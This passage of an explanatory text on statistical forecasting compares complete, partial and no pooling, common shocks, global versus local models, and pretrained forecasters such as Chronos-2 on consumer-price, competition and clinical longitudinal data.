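In the consumer price results, complete pooling has the lowest average error but is worse than individual estimation for more than half of the series. This is probably because some series are much noisier than others. Suppose two series have noise variances of 10 and 1, and imposing common coefficients adds 0.5 to the squared error of each. With seven coefficients and 60 periods, individual estimation gives squared errors of 11.17 and 1.12, and complete pooling gives 10.5 and 1.5. Pooling lowers the average from 6.14 to 6, although it forecasts the quieter series much worse. When series differ greatly in volatility, the average error can therefore fall even though the forecasts for many of them get worse.

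Empirical Bayes mostly avoids this harm by giving each series its own weight. It was significantly more accurate than individual estimation for 134 consumer price categories and significantly less accurate for none. Complete pooling was significantly more accurate than individual estimation for 35 categories and significantly less accurate for 60.

When records are even shorter, the form of the prior matters more. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) study such panels and shrink each unit's coefficients towards nearby clusters of units instead of one overall mean. Brown's rule for batting averages worked in much the same way.

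### Common shocks

The calculations behind pooling usually assume that different individuals' errors are independent. This is reasonable for patients, whose infections rarely coincide, but not for economies in a recession. If n units have errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent units. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 countries provide as much information about the average as 3.3 independent ones, and 1,000 countries provide hardly more. The population curve then remains uncertain however many individuals contribute to it. A forecaster needs more periods, because each new period brings a new shock.

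The same problem affects forecasting tests. If a recession makes every forecast for one quarter too high, 362 metropolitan areas don't provide 362 independent errors. Pesaran and colleagues therefore average the squared errors over all areas in each quarter and test the resulting series over time. The COVID-19 study has only one end date, so it has no such series to test. Conformal intervals built from many units' errors in one period would also be unreliable in the next, because none of those errors include the next period's shock.

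Shared predictors can account for some of the dependence between units. The house price regressions include last quarter's average growth in the region and the country, so even the "individual" forecasts use other areas' data, and pooling affects only the coefficients. Pesaran and colleagues note that pooled and Bayesian forecasts are optimal only if the remaining dependence between units is weak, and they leave strong common factors to other work.

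A good population curve can also remove much of the apparent dependence between countries. Raftery and colleagues studied eight South Asian countries where life expectancy rose over the period, and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the countries' life expectancies. The correlations between the model's errors ranged from −0.28 to 0.34 and averaged 0.04. Each error correlation was calculated from only about ten five-year gains, so a moderate correlation between particular countries could go unnoticed.

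Correlation between countries' forecast errors matters most for totals. Suppose 100 countries of equal size each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10%. The error of their total has a standard deviation of 1% if the errors are independent, but 5.5% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. A model that ignores this correlation can give correct intervals for every country but a far too narrow interval for the world.

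ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the United Nations' estimated probability of world population peaking this century rose from 30% to 80% within a decade. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* attributes the earlier peak partly to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China. A forecast error in one very large country can change the world total as much as an error shared by many small ones, so the revision alone can't show how strongly countries' errors are correlated.

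## Forecasting models trained on many series at once

A retailer with thousands of products often fits one forecasting model, called a global model, to all the products' sales records. A global model has a single set of parameters estimated from all the series, and it forecasts each series from that series' recent past. A local model is fitted to one series alone, which amounts to no pooling.

In a hierarchical model, each individual has their own parameters, drawn from a shared distribution. A global model uses the same parameters for every individual, but two individuals still get different forecasts if their pasts differ. The regressions that forecast a mouse's day-21 weight from its last known weight were small global models.

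### One rule, different forecasts

Suppose again that patients' levels have a mean of 70 and a variance of 100, and that the noise in each reading has a variance of 50. A clinic takes many patients with four readings each and regresses the fourth reading on the first three. With enough patients, least squares gives

forecast = 10 + 0.286 × (sum of the first three readings)

A patient whose readings average 60 gets a forecast of 61.4, and one whose readings average 80 gets 78.6, the same as the partially pooled forecasts in the earlier example. The three coefficients add up to the shrinkage weight, 0.857, although the clinic never estimated a between-individual variance.

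The same is true of slopes. If all patients have the same visit schedule, Laird and Ware's forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings, so a global linear regression can reproduce it. But the regression works for only one schedule. If a patient has a single reading, that reading needs a weight of 0.667, which the hierarchical formula gives and the regression does not. The regression also has one coefficient for every past reading, whereas the hierarchical model in this example has only three parameters (the mean and the two variances). With few patients, the hierarchical model should therefore forecast better if its assumptions are right.

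### Can one model replace many local ones?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that a global model can produce the same forecasts as separate local models, even when the series are dissimilar. A local method is a fixed procedure that fits a model to a record and produces a forecast, so identical records always lead to identical forecasts. A single function must therefore exist that maps each record to the forecast its local model would have made. Forecasters used to reserve global models for similar series.

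This doesn't hold for regression in general. If one task is to predict ice cream sales from temperature and another is to predict umbrella sales, the same temperature requires two different predictions.

The proof shows only that a suitable function exists. Training may not find that function, which may also need more past values than the local models did. For example, suppose two patients both score 80 today, but one has been losing 1 point a year and the other 4. Their local models can be "subtract 1" and "subtract 4", which use only the latest score. A global model that uses only the latest score must give both patients the same forecast. With the last two scores, it can use the rule "twice the latest score minus the one before", which gives 79 and 76.

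Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue that global models can afford this extra complexity. Suppose there are K independent series, each with N effectively independent observations, and errors range from 0 to 1. If fitting means choosing among C candidate functions for the whole set, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new data < error on past data + √[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

A local method that chooses among three functions for each of K series has 3ᴷ possible combinations, while a global method that chooses one of the three for all the series has only three options. With 100 series, 50 observations each and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is 0.107 for the local method and 0.022 for the global one. The global bound would be as loose as the local one only if the global method chose among 3¹⁰⁰ functions. If autoregressions have one parameter per past value, a hundred local models that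 each use two past values have 200 parameters in total, which makes them as complex as one global model that uses 200 past values.

A tighter bound on error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and shocks that affect many series at once violate the assumption that the series are independent. The argument also compares global models only with no pooling, where each series is fitted separately. It assumes each series' parameters can be chosen freely, whereas a hierarchical model restricts them through a shared distribution.

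### Results on forecasting competitions

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas on public datasets. On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a global linear model using the last 25 months forecast better than all their local benchmarks. It has 25 coefficients, while separate ARIMA models, a standard local method, need about 1,600 parameters in total for the same series. The local methods also had an advantage because they were given the length of the seasonal cycle in advance.

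The global model's error fell by almost 30% when it used 13 past months instead of 12, probably because 13 months are enough to add last year's change over the same period to the latest value. However, Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared all these lengths on the test data, and a forecaster would have to choose one beforehand.

A global model can also be too simple. On the M3 monthly series, the linear version was much less accurate than the local methods, though a neural network nearly matched them. The hardest test combined all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, from hourly to yearly, with only 12 past values as input. Error was measured as the mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naïve forecast on the series' own past. The local methods scored 0.76 to 0.77, the global linear model 0.93 and a global neural network 0.81. Adding each series' measurement frequency and some other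 features as inputs reduced the network's error to 0.76. Information about the type of series can therefore improve a global model's forecasts, even though the proof doesn't require it.

In another test, splitting the 48,000 monthly M4 series into ten random groups, each with its own linear model, reduced the error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that similarity between series does not explain the success of global models. That conclusion is too strong, because each random group contains roughly the same mix of series as the full set. The test shows that one linear model was too simple for these data, but the series could still have a lot in common.

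*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2021) reports that global methods also did well in a competition to forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. All these results are averages over series, and the consumer price test showed that complete pooling can lower the average error while making most forecasts worse.

### Pretraining as a prior

A pretrained forecasting model is a global model trained on a very large collection of series and then applied to new ones without refitting. Its training data act as a prior. Suppose a network is trained on simulated patients like those in the regression example. If it learns to minimise squared error, its forecast after three readings averaging 60 will approach the posterior mean, 61.4. The network's parameters encode the prior, and a forecast takes a single pass through the network.

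*TabPFN* (2025) explains a pretrained network for data tables as approximate Bayesian inference. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) is more cautious about explaining forecasting models this way, because the supporting theory comes from work outside time series.

Whether the prior suits a patient depends on the series used to train the model. Amazon trained Chronos-2 on tens of millions of artificial series and on real series from energy, weather, transport, web traffic, computing and other fields, but the listed sources include no patient registries.

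Extra training on the right population can make a model's forecasts much more accurate. An extended version of *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, using a score that is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always predicting the average flow. Given weather data but no further training, the model had a median score of 0.68. After extra training on the catchments' own records from 1970 to 1999, it matched a specialised group of networks that scored 0.90.

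### Reading related series at forecast time

Most pretrained models use only the history of the series they forecast. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) can also use related series, much as target-constrained pooling uses other curves without refitting the original forecaster. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Transformers combine pieces of their input using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of the pieces.

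Chronos-2 cuts each series into blocks of 16 time steps. It alternates between time attention, which combines the blocks of one series, and group attention, which combines blocks at the same position in time from different series in a group. The user chooses which series to pool by assigning them to groups. If every series has its own group, the model forecasts each one separately.

The model learned to use related series entirely from artificial examples, such as series that mix others or follow them with a delay. It outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each future date.

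Unlike partial pooling, group attention in Chronos-2 cannot pull a patient's level toward the population mean. Before a series enters the network, Chronos-2 subtracts the series' past average and divides by its past standard deviation. A patient who scores 80, 84 and 85 then gives the same input as one who scores 40, 44 and 45, so the input doesn't show whether a patient is above or below the others in the group. The network can use only the shape of the other patients' courses. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's tests of a global network on similarly rescaled data, adding each series' original scale as an extra input reduced the mean absolute error by about 2.5%.

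Matching by position in time doesn't suit patients of different ages. Chronos-2 accepts covariates with known future values, so a clinic could instead line up older patients' records by age and enter them as such covariates, but the published case studies don't test this.

### How much do related series add?

The cleanest test compares two versions of the same model. Ansari and colleagues trained one version of Chronos-2 with group attention and one without it. The percentages below come from their published scores on three collections of forecasting tasks:

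| Collection | Tasks | Reduction in point forecast error | Reduction in quantile forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates | 6% | 6% |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 27 tasks, mostly short series | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 tasks, many with long series | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The 6% gain cannot be attributed to pooling alone, because group attention also lets the model use covariates such as promotions and weather forecasts. When Ansari and colleagues divided fev-bench by type of task, the gain was largest on tasks with covariates and only modest on tasks that involved forecasting several series together.

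The other two collections contain few covariates, so they show the effect of related series more clearly. The gain is larger for short records, as expected from the theory of pooling, but still small. Changing the learning rate, a training setting, had about as large an effect on the point forecast score on Chronos Benchmark II. *Falcon-X* (2026), which presents a competing model, found that turning group attention on or off made almost no difference to Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval. In *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026), leaving out in-context examples lowered another model's skill score on fev-bench only from 46.8% to 46.4%.

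These small gains don't measure the full benefit of pooling, because a pretrained model without group attention already has a prior from millions of other series. On Chronos Benchmark II, the version without group attention had about 5% less error than a combination of local statistical methods. Using related series reduced the remaining error by 2%. Most of the benefit over local forecasting thus came from pretraining, though the difference in model type could account for some of it.

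Training on many series can help more when the series are closely related. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of German consumer prices. Forecasting each component separately was about as accurate as standard local methods. Forecasting related products together was more accurate and beat the best local method on most items. Joint forecasts of respiratory infections in 31 European countries also improved on separate ones, mainly beyond one week ahead. That test ran from October 2024 to January 2026, so it covers little more than one winter, and the countries' errors are unlikely to be independent.

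The records in most of these tests are long by clinical standards. Even the "short" series in Chronos Benchmark II average up to 300 time steps. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) uses series closer to clinical length, comparing a hierarchical model with separate Bayesian fits at 10, 20 or 50 observations per series. It finds the largest gain from pooling at 10 observations.

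### Comparisons on longitudinal records

Few studies compare neural networks with hierarchical models on the same people. *Automated generation of personalized trajectories of aging phenotypes with DyViA-GAN* uses two earlier measurements per person to forecast how measures of ageing develop. Mixed-effects models had an RMSE of 0.49, better than one version of the neural network and about equal to another. The network could produce curves that rise and then fall, while the mixed-effects forecasts were nearly straight, but this flexibility did not lower the average error.

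Transformers can overfit small datasets and perform worse than much simpler models, according to *A Statistical Perspective on Transformers for Small Longitudinal Cohort Data*. Its approach starts from a linear autoregression and adds only a minimal form of attention.

Another option is to build the hierarchical model into the training data. *Amortized In-Context Mixed Effect Transformer Models* (Ojeda, Huisinga and colleagues, 2025) does this for drug concentrations in the blood. Each simulated study has its own average rates of absorption and elimination. Each simulated patient has rates drawn from a normal distribution around those averages, which then drift as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The network trains on hundreds of thousands of these simulated records. For a real trial, it takes the other participants' records and a few early, irregularly timed measurements from the new patient,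 and forecasts that patient's later concentrations.

Ojeda and colleagues report that their model forecasts more accurately than nonlinear mixed-effects models on public datasets. This is the strongest result for neural networks on sparse patient records, but it depends on decades of knowledge about how drugs move through the body. A similar model for lung function would need a realistic simulator of the disease.

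*BITS* (2026) tested three general pretrained models on irregular series without further training. They generally performed worse than specialised methods, especially on very sparse data such as PhysioNet's hospital records. Missing values seemed to be a bigger obstacle than uneven timing.

Chronos-2 requires evenly spaced data. If a clinic puts a patient's nine yearly readings on a monthly grid to combine them with more frequent records, 88 of the 97 months have no reading. On a yearly grid, the nine readings don't fill one block of 16, and Ansari and colleagues say accuracy drops with fewer than about ten observations. They also warn that sharing information between unrelated series can make forecasts worse, and recommend testing the model with and without sharing.

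A patient with no readings is even harder to forecast, because Chronos-2 doesn't accept fixed characteristics such as sex or birth cohort. *TMAML* (2026) notes that pretrained models generally can't use these characteristics, though some global models trained on a single dataset can.

Neural forecasts are also harder to check. A doctor can look at a hierarchical model's mean curve and notice an implausible shape, such as the late upturn in the Chinese cystic fibrosis data. A pretrained network has no such curve and no explicit shrinkage weight. A clinic can raise one reading by a point and see how far the forecast moves, but the result applies only to that reading in that record.

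Chronos-2 also gives separate quantiles for each future date, but not how the values on different dates are related. A clinic can read off the chance that a patient's score will be below 40 in two years, but not the chance that it will fall below 40 at some point before then. A Gaussian process or mixed-effects model gives both.
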